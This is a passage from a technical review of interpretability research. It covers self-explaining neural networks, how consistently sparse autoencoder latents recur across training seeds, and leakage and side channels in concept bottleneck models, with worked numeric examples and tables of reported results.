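A model can have any of these without the others. Suppose the inputs are pairs of numbers, and a network has two units. In one run the units compute x₁ and x₂, and in another they compute (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. All four change smoothly with the input, but none of them appears in both runs. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 when x₁ becomes positive may return in every run, yet it responds differently to −0.001 and 0.001. Random directions that a designer freezes at the start never move during training, but each seed gives different ones. Two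 runs can also agree at every step while their units turn together from (1, 0) to (0, 1). (The consistency term in C²R concerns something else again, namely how a latent's activity spreads over the inputs in one batch.)

### Self-explaining neural networks

The best-known loss term for stability under input changes belongs to the self-explaining neural network, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) introduced in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. A linear model is easy to explain because its output is a sum of features times fixed coefficients. A self-explaining network keeps the sum but computes new coefficients for every input:

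f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) is the score of concept i and θᵢ(x) is its relevance. The explanation of an output is the list of concepts with their relevances. In a classifier of handwritten digits, for example, a concept that seemed to stand for diagonal strokes contributed strongly to two of the predictions.

The formula alone guarantees very little. With the single concept h(x) = x, the relevance θ(x) = F(x)/x reproduces any function F away from zero, however complicated. For a relevance to work like a coefficient, a small rise in concept i has to change the output by θᵢ times that rise, so θᵢ must be the local derivative of the output with respect to the concept. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could not easily enforce this directly, so they used the chain rule to turn it into a condition on the slopes with respect to the input:

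L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J(x)‖

where J(x) holds the slope of every concept with respect to every entry of the input. By the product rule, ∇f is Σ θᵢ∇hᵢ + Σ hᵢ∇θᵢ. The penalty subtracts the first of these sums, which leaves

L_θ = ‖Σᵢ hᵢ(x) ∇θᵢ(x)‖

It is zero when the relevances are constant near x.

The stability penalty conflicts with the task when the target is a nonlinear function of the concepts. If the only concept is x and the target is x², the relevance must be x for their product to be correct. At x = 3 the relevance is 3, but the slope of the output is 6, so the penalty is the difference, 3. The network can reduce this penalty only by making its output less accurate, so a large penalty weight λ pushes it towards a different function.

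On the digits this conflict was mild. Accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at λ = 1, the highest value that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried, and every other value gave a result in between. To measure stability, they searched near each input x for the x′ that maximises

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

On criminal risk scores and breast-cancer records, raising λ, the weight on the stability penalty, made the relevances more stable. The paper describes a trade-off between stability and accuracy, although the penalty often raised accuracy, probably by acting as a regulariser. In one example, two defendants' records differed only in race, and the penalty brought their explanations closer together.

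The relevances were also much more stable than explanations from LIME and SHAP, two methods that probe a trained model from outside. The search for the worst nearby input used gradients for the self-explaining network but only 40 to 200 trials for LIME and SHAP. The comparison probably understates the difference, because a weaker search finds less instability.

### What the penalty leaves open

The penalty ensures stability only where the function's slope changes gradually, because even correct derivatives can change abruptly. For example, if the output is |x| and the concept is x, the relevance is −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. The penalty is zero everywhere except at x = 0, yet between −0.01 and 0.01 the relevance changes by 2, which is 100 times the change in input.

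The stability loss also does not restrict the concept scores. If a little noise changes the scores from (1, 0) to (0, 1) while the relevances stay at (2, 1), the measured instability is zero, even though the output now comes entirely from the other concept. In the extreme case, one concept's score could be the model's final output, with a relevance of 1 for every input, and the explanation would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

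Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reduce this danger by computing the concepts with a smaller network than the relevances, and by requiring that the input can be reconstructed from a few active concepts. These constraints do not ensure that the concepts are useful. In Koh and colleagues' X-ray experiment, linear probes recovered the radiologists' measurements no better from a self-explaining network than from an ordinary one.

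Stability can conflict with faithfulness when the explanation method is separate from the network. A method that gives the same explanation for every input has an instability of zero, but its explanations show nothing about how the network works. In a self-explaining network, the relevances are used to compute the output, so constant relevances are faithful, but they restrict the model to a linear function of its concepts.

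Stability and faithfulness conflict when a network changes its method between similar inputs. Suppose a network approves a loan if income exceeds 30,000, and otherwise only if savings exceed 10,000. Two applicants each have savings of more than 10,000. One earns 29,990 and is approved because of savings, while the other earns 30,010 and is approved because of income, so a faithful explanation has to differ between them. Smoothing only the explanation would hide the change in method, and smoothing the network would change who gets a loan.

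Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added noise to an image of a digit that changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001, yet the explanations from other methods varied considerably. They count this against those methods. They may be right, but a network can reach the same output by different steps, in which case the explanation should change too. Removing the features named in each explanation and measuring the drop in the output would help show whether the network's steps changed or only the explanation did. They use this kind of test for faithfulness, and it is easy to run on their own design, where setting a concept's relevance to zero removes that concept exactly.

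### Matching latents between runs

A sparse autoencoder has no fixed order for its latents, so latent 7 in one run may correspond to latent 20,000 in the next. Researchers therefore match latents by direction. Best-pair matching gives each latent in run A its most similar latent in run B. Hungarian matching, named after the algorithm that computes it, pairs the latents one to one so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. Suppose each run has two latents, with these cosines:

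| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Best-pair matching assigns B1 to both A1 and A2, which averages 0.875. Hungarian matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, which averages 0.825, because the only other one-to-one pairing averages 0.6.

The two methods nearly agree on real autoencoders. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that 98% of the latents matched by either method were matched by both.

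Measured stability also depends on how a paper summarizes the cosines between paired latents. Some papers report the average cosine, and others report the share of latents above a threshold, usually 0.7. An average of 0.8 could mean that every latent has a cosine of 0.8 with its partner, in which case all of them pass the threshold. It could also mean that 60% have a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.575, in which case only 60% pass.

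### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same latent in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the latents were shared. The figure was 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. Overlap fell when the dictionary had more latents or more of them were active at once, and rose with longer training.

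Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They report an average cosine of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents, also on Pythia-160M. This is compatible with the 42%, which is a share rather than an average and comes from a larger dictionary on a different part of the network. They also chose the settings that gave the highest agreement. That choice can worsen reconstruction, which keeps improving as k rises even after agreement starts to fall.

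Agreement was much higher for latents that were active more often, averaging 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most common. Matched latents with higher cosines also had more similar descriptions. When a language model rated the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10, the pairs with the lowest cosines scored 1.7 and those with the highest scored 8.3.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 from different seeds. They call a latent stable if it returns in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it returns in at most 5%. Comparing several designs shows what more agreement costs:

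| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable (%) | Unstable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4 | 0.6 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9 | 5.3 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2 | 9.8 |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9 | 11.8 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2 | 3.8 |

At about 60 active latents per token, the L1 penalty gives far more stable latents than TopK but reconstructs worse. It can nearly match the reconstruction of TopK with k = 32, but only by using almost three times as many latents per token. JumpReLU matches the reconstruction of TopK with k = 80 and is more stable, but uses somewhat more active latents. A designer can therefore gain stability by accepting either worse reconstruction or more active latents.

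Paulo and Belrose found autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK autoencoders, whereas Song and colleagues found the reverse. Song and colleagues' L1 autoencoders had many rarely active latents that lowered their average stability, which may explain the difference. Because results vary this much with the set-up, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting seed agreement alongside reconstruction loss.

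### Tying directions to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, try to make training runs agree by restricting the decoder directions. Each direction must be a weighted average of data points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If the data points are (4, 0) and (0, 2), equal weights give (2, 1), but no allowed weights give (1, −1). Since a real dataset has too many points to use directly, they group the points into 32,000 clusters and use the average of each cluster (its centroid) instead. A relaxed version adds a short, freely learned vector to each direction.

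They compared four runs of each design on the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents:

| Design | Average matched cosine | Variance explained (%) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.94 | 0.838 |
| TopK | 0.542 | 89.52 | 0.728 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 0.927 | 89.34 | 0.973 |

This design raises agreement by 0.385 over TopK and lowers reconstruction by 0.18 percentage points. It also makes the latents less distinct. Coherence, shown in the last column, is normally the highest cosine between any two directions in the dictionary, and a value of 0.973 means some latents are nearly duplicates.

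The code that Fel and colleagues published suggests that initialization also contributes to the agreement. Each decoder direction starts at one of the centroids, so runs that share their centroids begin with the same dictionary. The restriction alone does not explain the agreement, because weighted averages of (4, 0) and (0, 2) cover every direction between the two axes and so still allow infinitely many dictionaries.

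*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) tests this by starting ordinary TopK autoencoders from the centroids without restricting them afterwards. The scores below measure disagreement, so lower is more stable:

| Design | Vision model | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, start from centroids | 0.068 | 0.112 |

In this test, the shared starting point produces the agreement and the restriction reduces it. The archetypal version also had the worst reconstruction in both settings, which conflicts with the small loss in reconstruction quality that Fel and colleagues report.

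Agreement between autoencoders is weak evidence about the network if it comes from starting them with the same initialization. Two autoencoders frozen at the same random directions would agree perfectly without having learned anything. Paulo and Belrose raise a related concern about a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, whose developers used the same seed for all of them. The matches that other researchers found between layers probably depend on that choice. Sharing an initialization is still useful because it lets people reuse their labels after retraining.

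Fel and colleagues have stronger evidence from a test with known answers. They made 12 sets of four-object collages and measured how well the best single latent detected each object. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal design scored 0.945, against 0.814 for TopK and 0.768 for the clustering method alone. Training a TopK autoencoder initialized at the centroids would show how much of this gain also comes from the initialization.

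### Penalties and constraints on disagreement

The most direct stability term, proposed by Marks and colleagues in 2024, penalises differences between the latents of two autoencoders trained side by side. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Aligned Training* that this doubles the training compute. Because the two autoencoders are trained to agree, their agreement is not independent evidence of stability, so a proper test would compare them with autoencoders from a separate pair.

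*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) studies weight regularisation as a way to improve stability. In general, a penalty on squared weights can make training runs agree by selecting one of several equally good solutions. For example, if two weights matter only through their sum, which should be 2, then (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) work equally well, but the penalty selects (1, 1) from every starting point. It can't choose between rotated versions of the same weights, because a rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged.

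Brzozowski and Chung use a constraint instead of a loss. They require each latent's encoder direction w and decoder direction d to have an inner product of exactly 1, by computing w from a free vector a:

w = a + ((1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²) d

If d is (1, 0) and a is (0.2, 0.5), then w is (1, 0.5). The value of w · d is set to 1 because, with a single latent, reconstructing x = 3d requires an activation of 3, and w · x equals 3 only if w · d is 1. In ordinary autoencoders, many latents had a w · d near 0, and these tended to be hard to interpret.

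With the constraint, reconstruction improved, dead latents nearly disappeared, and results were more consistent across runs throughout training. But most of these autoencoders were trained on only 50 million tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share falls early in training regardless, so a method that only learns faster would also look more stable at that point. Brzozowski and Chung describe *Ablating Archetypes* as their own concurrent work, so the case against the archetypal design is not independent of the case for this alternative.

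### Unreal features or a sample of real ones

Paulo and Belrose conclude that latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features a model uses. Song and colleagues reply that even a pragmatic decomposition is far more useful to science when its latents recur across runs, and that suitable methods can make most of them recur. The disagreement depends on whether a latent that other runs don't share is an artefact of one run, a real feature that the others missed, or a different way of dividing up something every run found.

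A latent's description can score highly under any of the three explanations. Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more runs had better descriptions on average, but the descriptions of some unshared latents also scored highly. One unshared latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Autoencoders trained on random networks also produce latents with good descriptions.

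The argument that unstable latents are artefacts rests mainly on their small effect. In the GPT-2 experiments, unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, which more than offset this difference, but removing the unstable latents still damaged reconstruction and prediction much less. Word fragments appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable latents.

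Repeating the training on a GPT-2 with random weights made the stable share collapse. Agreement between seeds therefore distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which readability scores may not do.

Unstable latents could represent real features despite this control. A GPT-2 with random weights still represents which token it has received, and its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, while the autoencoder had 16,384 latents. Each run could have learned latents for a different subset of those tokens.

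Song and colleagues deliberately created a case in which correct dictionaries disagree. They generated data from 80 known features and trained autoencoders with 160 latents on it. The latents that best matched the 80 features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to them, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.77. The surplus latents had no features of their own to represent, and their roles differed between runs.

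Two runs can also divide the same content differently, so that none of their latents seem to be shared. Suppose a model stores the day of the week as a position on a circle. One run may place three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each latent's best match has a cosine of only 0.5, far below the threshold, even though the two sets cover the circle equally well.

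Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability is of this kind. In artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane, the ordinary features returned in nearly every run and the others in about a quarter of runs. In GPT-2, the space spanned by the unstable latents of one run also fitted the unstable latents of other runs well. However, that space is fairly large. Its effective dimension is around 60% of the layer's, compared with 80% for the stable latents. Part of this gap may exist because there were only about a fifth as many unstable latents as stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results do not prove that every unstable latent has this cause.

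More runs would help to test the sampling explanation. With nine autoencoders, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run. A model in which every run is equally likely to find any feature cannot explain both this figure and the 42% overlap between two runs. Both figures fit a mixture in which about 38% of the latents return every time and the rest come from a pool of nearly 300,000 features, of which each run finds about 7%. A model with two unknowns will always fit two measurements, so a better test is its prediction that with 30 runs only about 8% of latents would be unique to one run. The curve that best fitted Paulo and Belrose's results for this share instead levelled off above zero.

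A more direct test would be to take a latent found only in run A and check how run B reconstructs the same inputs. If B's reconstruction error points along A's latent, B missed what that latent captures. If B already reconstructs that part using other latents, the two runs have divided the same content differently. If removing that part of the representation never changes the language model's output, the latent is probably an artefact, at least for explaining behaviour.

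High agreement between runs would also need testing, because every run can make the same mistake. Absorption may be one such mistake, since it lowers the L1 penalty whatever the seed. A latent that seems to detect words starting with S could then fail to activate on "short" in every run.

### Changes during training

Agreement between runs usually grows as autoencoders train. Song and colleagues saw it rise steadily, and Gerasimov and colleagues tracked it from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, by which point the unstable share had levelled off at about 8%. These comparisons are between different runs at the same stage, so they do not measure feature drift, a change in a latent's meaning during training. Measuring drift requires comparing each latent's direction with its direction at an earlier step in the same run. This needs no matching because each latent keeps its place in the dictionary.

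Gerasimov and colleagues built an autoencoder from directions that had appeared in nearly every earlier run and then trained it briefly. Its explained variance recovered almost to the usual level, but some of the directions drifted to positions that other runs seldom found. Training for reconstruction can therefore move a latent away from a stable position, presumably because the new position lowers the error.

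A latent's meaning can change between training runs even if its encoder direction is fixed. Martin-Linares and Ling freeze the encoder directions of their core latents from one run to the next, but each run resets the biases. Suppose a latent tracks the size of a sum of money and its bias makes it active above 100. If the new bias raises that threshold to 10,000, the latent now detects only large sums, although its direction is the same. Because the directions are frozen, the 197 latents they kept are not independent rediscoveries, but their repeated selection does show that they stayed useful.

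Drift can also occur because the main network is still learning. If training swaps the roles of two neurons and adjusts the weights that follow to match, the output stays the same, but a frozen latent that used to respond to beaks now responds to feathers. Fitting an autoencoder to a finished model avoids this problem. Units built into a language model have to stay interpretable while everything around them changes. A loss that is low halfway through training may also rise later, as the independence loss of Steerling-8B does late in training.

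## Leakage and residual channels

Leakage is information in a concept score beyond the concept it is named for, and it can occur even when every score is correct. Suppose two bird species both have hooked beaks, and nothing else on the concept list tells them apart. The encoder scores "hooked beak" at 0.9 for the first species and 0.8 for the second. Both scores correctly indicate a hooked beak, but a predictor with a threshold of 0.85 can use them to tell the species apart, which would be impossible from the true concepts alone.

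The concept loss does little to prevent this leakage. Cross-entropy is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 0.22 for a score of 0.8. If the two species are equally common, scoring one species' beaks at 0.9 and the other's at 0.8 raises the average concept loss by 0.06 compared with scoring every beak at 0.9. The task loss, however, can fall from 0.69, its value when the model guesses between the two species, to nearly zero. Koh and colleagues gave each bird concept a loss weight of 0.01 in their joint bottleneck, which reduces the 0.06 increase to 0.0006.

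Leakage is even easier in sequential and joint bottlenecks that pass logits to the predictor. Logits are the numbers that a sigmoid function turns into probabilities. Logits of 5 and 10 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.99995. When the concept is present, the concept loss is below 0.01 for both, but the predictor receives inputs that differ by 5.

Leakage also makes manual corrections unreliable. If a user confirms that the second bird has a hooked beak by raising its score from 0.8 to 1, the predictor wrongly switches to the first species.

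### Three ways to train a bottleneck

The training mode determines whether the predictor can learn such a code and whether the encoder is trained to produce one. An independent predictor trains on labels of 0 or 1, so it cannot learn to use the difference between 0.8 and 0.9. A sequential predictor can, because it trains on the encoder's scores. The task loss did not shape these scores, but they may still differ between species, for instance because one species has a beak that is easier to see. In joint training, the task gradient also moves the scores further apart wherever that helps the predictor.

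Joint training therefore tends to raise task accuracy and leakage together. The gradient that makes the encoder better at detecting useful concepts also pushes it to fit any other useful information into the scores. The weight λ on the concept loss sets the balance. The joint bottleneck approaches an ordinary network as λ goes to zero and the sequential bottleneck as λ goes to infinity.

Koh and colleagues report these errors, where lower is better:

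| Training | Bird species wrong (%) | Bird concepts wrong (%) | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0 | 3.4 | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3 | 3.4 | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9 | 3.1 | 0.418 | 0.543 |

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou write that joint bottlenecks have lower concept accuracy because of leakage. In the bird results, joint bottlenecks have higher concept accuracy, and on the X-rays the difference is about as large as the spread between seeds.

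The table does not show how much of the joint model's gain on birds comes from leakage, since its concepts are also slightly more accurate. Rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 and refitting the predictor would give an upper estimate, because rounding also removes legitimate information, such as the difference between a doubtful beak scored 0.55 and an obvious one scored 0.99.

### Demonstrations and measures

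The first demonstrations of leakage date from 2021. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) credits Margeloiu and colleagues with showing it in joint training, and Mahinpei and colleagues with showing it later in sequential training. The second result was more surprising because a sequential encoder never receives a task gradient. The 2022 paper illustrates leakage with concepts that are irrelevant to the answer but still lead to high accuracy.

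For example, suppose a model of handwritten digits has only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4", and must tell 9s from 2s. Neither concept is present in any picture. But a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 2 does, so the encoder might score "is a 4" at 0.03 for a typical 9 and 0.001 for a typical 2. A predictor can separate the digits using those scores, even though the encoder learned only to recognise 3s and 4s.

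Hard concepts, which the model rounds to 0 or 1 before the predictor receives them, remove information carried by values between 0 and 1. A jointly trained encoder could still pass extra information by marking "long tail" as present for one short-tailed species so that the predictor recognises it. This would lower concept accuracy, which a tester can measure. If the task gradient is blocked from reaching the encoder, training no longer rewards such false labels.

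The more recent *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage directly, using two measures from Parisini and colleagues. Concept-task leakage is positive if a predicted concept contains more information about the answer than the true concept does. Interconcept leakage is positive if two predicted concepts depend on each other more strongly than the true ones do. In the beak example, the true concept contains no information about which of the two species a bird belongs to, but the predicted score contains one bit, so concept-task leakage detects the code.

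The paper uses these leakage scores because it trains a set of about equally accurate models with a penalty that makes their concept scores differ, which could reward models for filling their concept scores with unrelated information. On photographs of animals, neither leakage score was higher than for models trained without the penalty and selected by the same accuracy criterion. Matching on accuracy matters because a less accurate model may leak less simply by containing less information about the answer.

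Both leakage scores can miss information that two concepts encode jointly. Suppose two concepts are present in every picture, and each is assigned a value of 0.9 or 0.8. The bird belongs to the first species if the values match and to the second if they differ. When all four combinations are equally common, neither value alone contains information about the species, and the two values are independent. Both leakage scores are then zero, although the pair determines the species. A small neural network can use this code, but a linear predictor cannot.

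A possible remedy is the information bottleneck, which *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies to concept models. In its general form, this method penalises a representation for the information it keeps about the input, so the extra bit in the two-beak code would increase the penalty. But the penalty must be balanced against the task loss, so the method's success again depends on a loss weight.

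### Channels in the open

Other designs allow for incomplete concepts by carrying the missing information in a side channel. The simplest is a residual model, in which a neural network computes the answer from the concept scores c and a vector z whose entries have no named meaning. A hybrid version uses a readable rule to compute a score from the concepts, then adds a single number from the side channel. In rule-based versions, the side channel determines which rule applies to the concepts.

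Concept embedding models hide the channel inside the concepts. For each concept i, the network computes two vectors from the input, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept score:

zᵢ = cᵢ zᵢ,₁ + (1 − cᵢ) zᵢ,₂

If two birds both have a score of 1 for "hooked beak", the predictor receives the "present" vector for each. That vector depends on the picture, so it might be (0.3, 0.9) for one bird and (0.7, 0.1) for the other. The predictor can therefore use differences between the birds that the score doesn't show the user. Rounding the score doesn't remove this extra information, because it is in the vectors.

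Debot and Marra describe all these designs with one probabilistic model:

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(z|x) p(y|c, z)

The sum runs over all values of the concepts c and the side channel z. The designs differ in what z is and in how the predictor p(y|c, z) uses it. In a concept embedding model, z is the full set of paired vectors.

Because every design has this form, the same test works for all of them. In default mode, the model runs normally. In bottleneck mode, Debot and Marra replace p(z|x) with a distribution p(z) that ignores the input, so the answer can depend on the input only through the concepts. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which both modes give the same answer, so a high score means the model relies little on the side channel.

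For that example, Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%. An interval as narrow as theirs would require roughly 4,600 test inputs. The score also needs a baseline, because if 90% of the correct answers are "no", a bottleneck mode that ignores the concepts and always answers "no" will agree with an accurate default mode about 90% of the time.

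The older concept completeness score of Havasi and colleagues measures how much of the information about the answer the concepts contain. Debot and Marra show that this score can be perfect even when the model bypasses the concepts. For example, a linear predictor might have its only nonzero weight on one side-channel neuron, whose value depends only on information in the concepts. The completeness score is then 1, but a user who inspects the weights learns only that the answer depends on an unnamed number.

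### Controlling the side channel

Debot and Marra add their measure to the usual task and concept losses as a penalty, equal to β times the distance between the probabilities in default mode and those in bottleneck mode. Suppose the concepts alone can give the right answer a probability of 0.6, and the side channel raises it to 0.9. The task loss is then 0.51 without the channel and 0.11 with it. If the distance is the difference in probability, using the channel adds a penalty of 0.3β. With β = 1, the task loss and penalty total 0.41, so using the channel still gives a lower loss than the concepts alone. With β = 2, the total is 0.71, and the loss is lower without the channel.

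Debot and Marra tested five designs on two datasets. In one, the models are given two handwritten digits and predict their sum. The concepts are the digits' identities, which are sufficient for the task. In the other, the models predict whether a celebrity is male, young or attractive from the remaining labelled attributes, which are not sufficient. For each design, they varied β from 0 to 5 and plotted accuracy against SIS, keeping only the settings on the Pareto front.

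Models trained for accuracy alone had low SIS, even on the digits, where a predictor with enough capacity needs no side channel. The ordinary loss does not favour the concepts over an equally useful unnamed vector. With the penalty, the more flexible designs remained highly accurate on the digits while relying almost entirely on the concepts rather than the side channel. On the celebrity photographs, the penalty produced a range of trade-offs between accuracy and SIS.

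On the digits, linear predictors were either accurate and fully dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. Debot and Marra explain this with a task whose answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts separates the cases. If the side channel supplies "first but not second" and "second but not first", a linear layer can solve the task by adding them. The model then depends on the side channel even though the channel contains no information beyond the concepts.

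One rule-based design should have avoided this problem, because several rules together can express a nonlinear function. It failed at first, but reached nearly perfect accuracy and SIS once Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree. The poor curve came from how the model learned its rules, so an apparent trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may be a failure of training.

The curves probably overstate the penalty's benefit somewhat. For most models trained without it, Debot and Marra replaced the side channel's vector with its average over the training data, an input that may never have occurred during training. Models trained with the penalty learned a replacement during training. Some of the low SIS in models trained without the penalty could therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than from missing information. The front also shows the best of many settings,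 so a single run may do worse.

Two other remedies helped less on the celebrity photographs. Switching off the whole side channel for random batches raised SIS only to the extent that accuracy did not suffer. Training a concept-only part on its own error and adding a separate side channel raised SIS slightly. The second remedy resembles the detached residual of Barbiero and colleagues, which does not limit how often the residual overrides the readable part.

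Correcting concepts by hand also worked better with the penalty, because the model's predictions depended more on those concepts.

### Keeping the channel from repeating the concepts

Another kind of loss term is designed to make the side channel hold only what the concepts leave out. Ismail and colleagues used one in concept bottleneck generative models, which produce data, such as images, from named concepts and an unknown part. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) adopts their orthogonality loss, which lowers the cosine similarity between the vector for the known concepts and the vector for the unknown part. The loss is meant to keep the unknown part from being just a transformation of the known concepts, because a copy of a concept there could counteract a user's change to that concept.

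The unknown vector can encode a known concept even when its cosine with the known vector is zero. Suppose the known vector is (1, 0) for birds with hooked beaks and (−1, 0) for the rest, while the unknown vector is (0, 1) for birds with hooked beaks and (0, −1) for the rest. The two vectors are orthogonal for every bird, but either one is enough to tell whether the beak is hooked.

Covariance across inputs does detect this copy, because the first entry of the known vector and the second entry of the unknown one always change together. Andersson, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing*, therefore replace the cosine loss with a penalty on the cross-covariance:

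L = ‖Cov(u, ĉ)‖²

Here ĉ holds the predicted concepts and u the unknown factors. Unlike a cosine, the covariance penalty works when ĉ and u have different lengths. The model predicts how a particular cell's gene activity would look under, say, another treatment. In tests on artificial cells with known answers, the covariance penalty gave better predictions than the cosine loss when each concept was a single score.

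Like an L1 penalty, the covariance penalty falls when the network shrinks u and enlarges the later weights to compensate. A ReLU on u leaves positive values unchanged, so it does not prevent them from shrinking towards zero, contrary to what Andersson and colleagues say.

Their proof that the penalty decouples the two parts is also limited. It uses a linear approximation of the network around the average input and shows that small changes there have no covariance, so any dependence that this approximation misses can remain. Madsen and colleagues based their independence loss on this work.

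### A dependence that covariance misses

Traeuble, de Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *When Covariance Is Not Enough*, constructed an example in which this limit ruins the result. In a simplified version, each person has a signature, an activity of +1 or −1 in some genes, which triples in the ileum, the last part of the small intestine. To predict the activity in a person's ileum from a cell in other tissue, the model should therefore turn 1 into 3 and −1 into −3.

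Suppose activity is ±1 in one tissue and ±3 in the other. If the unknown part u stores only the sign, the decoder has to use the tissue concept to get the size right, and changing the concept gives the correct prediction. If u stores the raw activity, the decoder can copy it and ignore the concept, in which case changing the concept leaves a prediction of 1 unchanged when it should become 3. The covariance penalty cannot favour storing the sign, because both versions of u average zero in each tissue and therefore have zero covariance with the tissue. However, the raw activity still identifies the tissue completely, since u² is 1 in one tissue and 9 in the other.

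Traeuble and colleagues simulated 240,000 cells from 150 people and kept 20 people out of training. They compared the predicted ileum cells with each person's actual ones, and divided the error by that of using typical ileum cells from other people. A result below 1 means that the prediction captured something about the individual. As an alternative to covariance, they used a normalised form of HSIC with a Gaussian kernel, computed on batches of 512 cells. When the tissue changed the variance of the signature, the median results were:

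| Penalty | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| HSIC | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.21 | 2.16 |

The covariance penalty failed at every weight. In a matching simulation where the tissue added the same shift for everyone, covariance alone gave 0.06 to 0.09, so the failure comes from the kind of dependence, not the penalty's strength. HSIC fixed the problem, but at λ = 5 the combined penalty produced large changes that no longer resembled real cells, even in the simpler simulation.

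Data from patients with inflammatory bowel disease gave the same ranking. The task was to predict ileum stem cells from rectal ones, with all 4,100 real ileum stem cells kept out of training. The covariance penalty alone scored 0.95 and 0.96 at two weights, and both penalties together scored 0.41. With the covariance penalty alone, the predictions were hardly closer to the target than unedited cells, and at the lower weight the decoder barely responded to the tissue concept.

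These results come from one random seed, one simulator and one type of real cell, but they show that a Gaussian kernel can be practical as a training loss at this scale.

A side channel that is completely independent of the concepts could still determine the answer, because it could hold task information that no concept covers and the model could rely on that alone. Independence is also not necessary, since a predictor that ignores the channel is interpretable whatever the channel contains. Debot and Marra add that independence can do harm. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the task and the side channel chooses which rule to apply, an independent channel can only choose at random.

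### Reading a small accuracy cost

In Debot and Marra's celebrity experiment, the most accurate linear models reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it. To predict whether someone is young, the unpenalised model put many of its largest weights on unnamed neurons, while the penalised one put them on concepts such as grey hair. Weights are an imperfect guide to a neuron's influence, because they also depend on the neuron's scale. Still, a reader could not tell from the accuracies alone that the models worked differently.

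Suppose an ordinary network has 90% accuracy and a concept model with a side channel has 89.8%. If the concept model still reaches 89% with the channel off, its concepts are nearly sufficient for the task. If it falls to 60%, the 0.2-point gap mostly reflects how little the concepts constrained the model. The accuracy with the channel off therefore belongs next to the headline figure, along with SIS.

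A side channel can also be idle. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures how much each side-channel neuron varies across inputs. On celebrity photographs, the side channel's single neuron had zero variance, so it carried no information. On pictures of clothing, the neurons for trousers and bags, which the concepts identify completely, varied little in some tests, while those for shirts and T-shirts varied a lot. Low variance is good evidence that a channel is idle only if later weights do not magnify the small variations.

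Counting concepts does not replace these checks. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, rightly object that accuracy alone favours models with very large concept lists, and they propose a score that divides accuracy by a penalty on the number of concepts. Distinguishing 200 bird species takes at least eight yes-or-no concepts in theory, so a model that used eight and made no mistakes would score a perfect 1. A model could also score 1 by encoding the species in the decimals of eight concept values, even if the concepts had little to do with the species.

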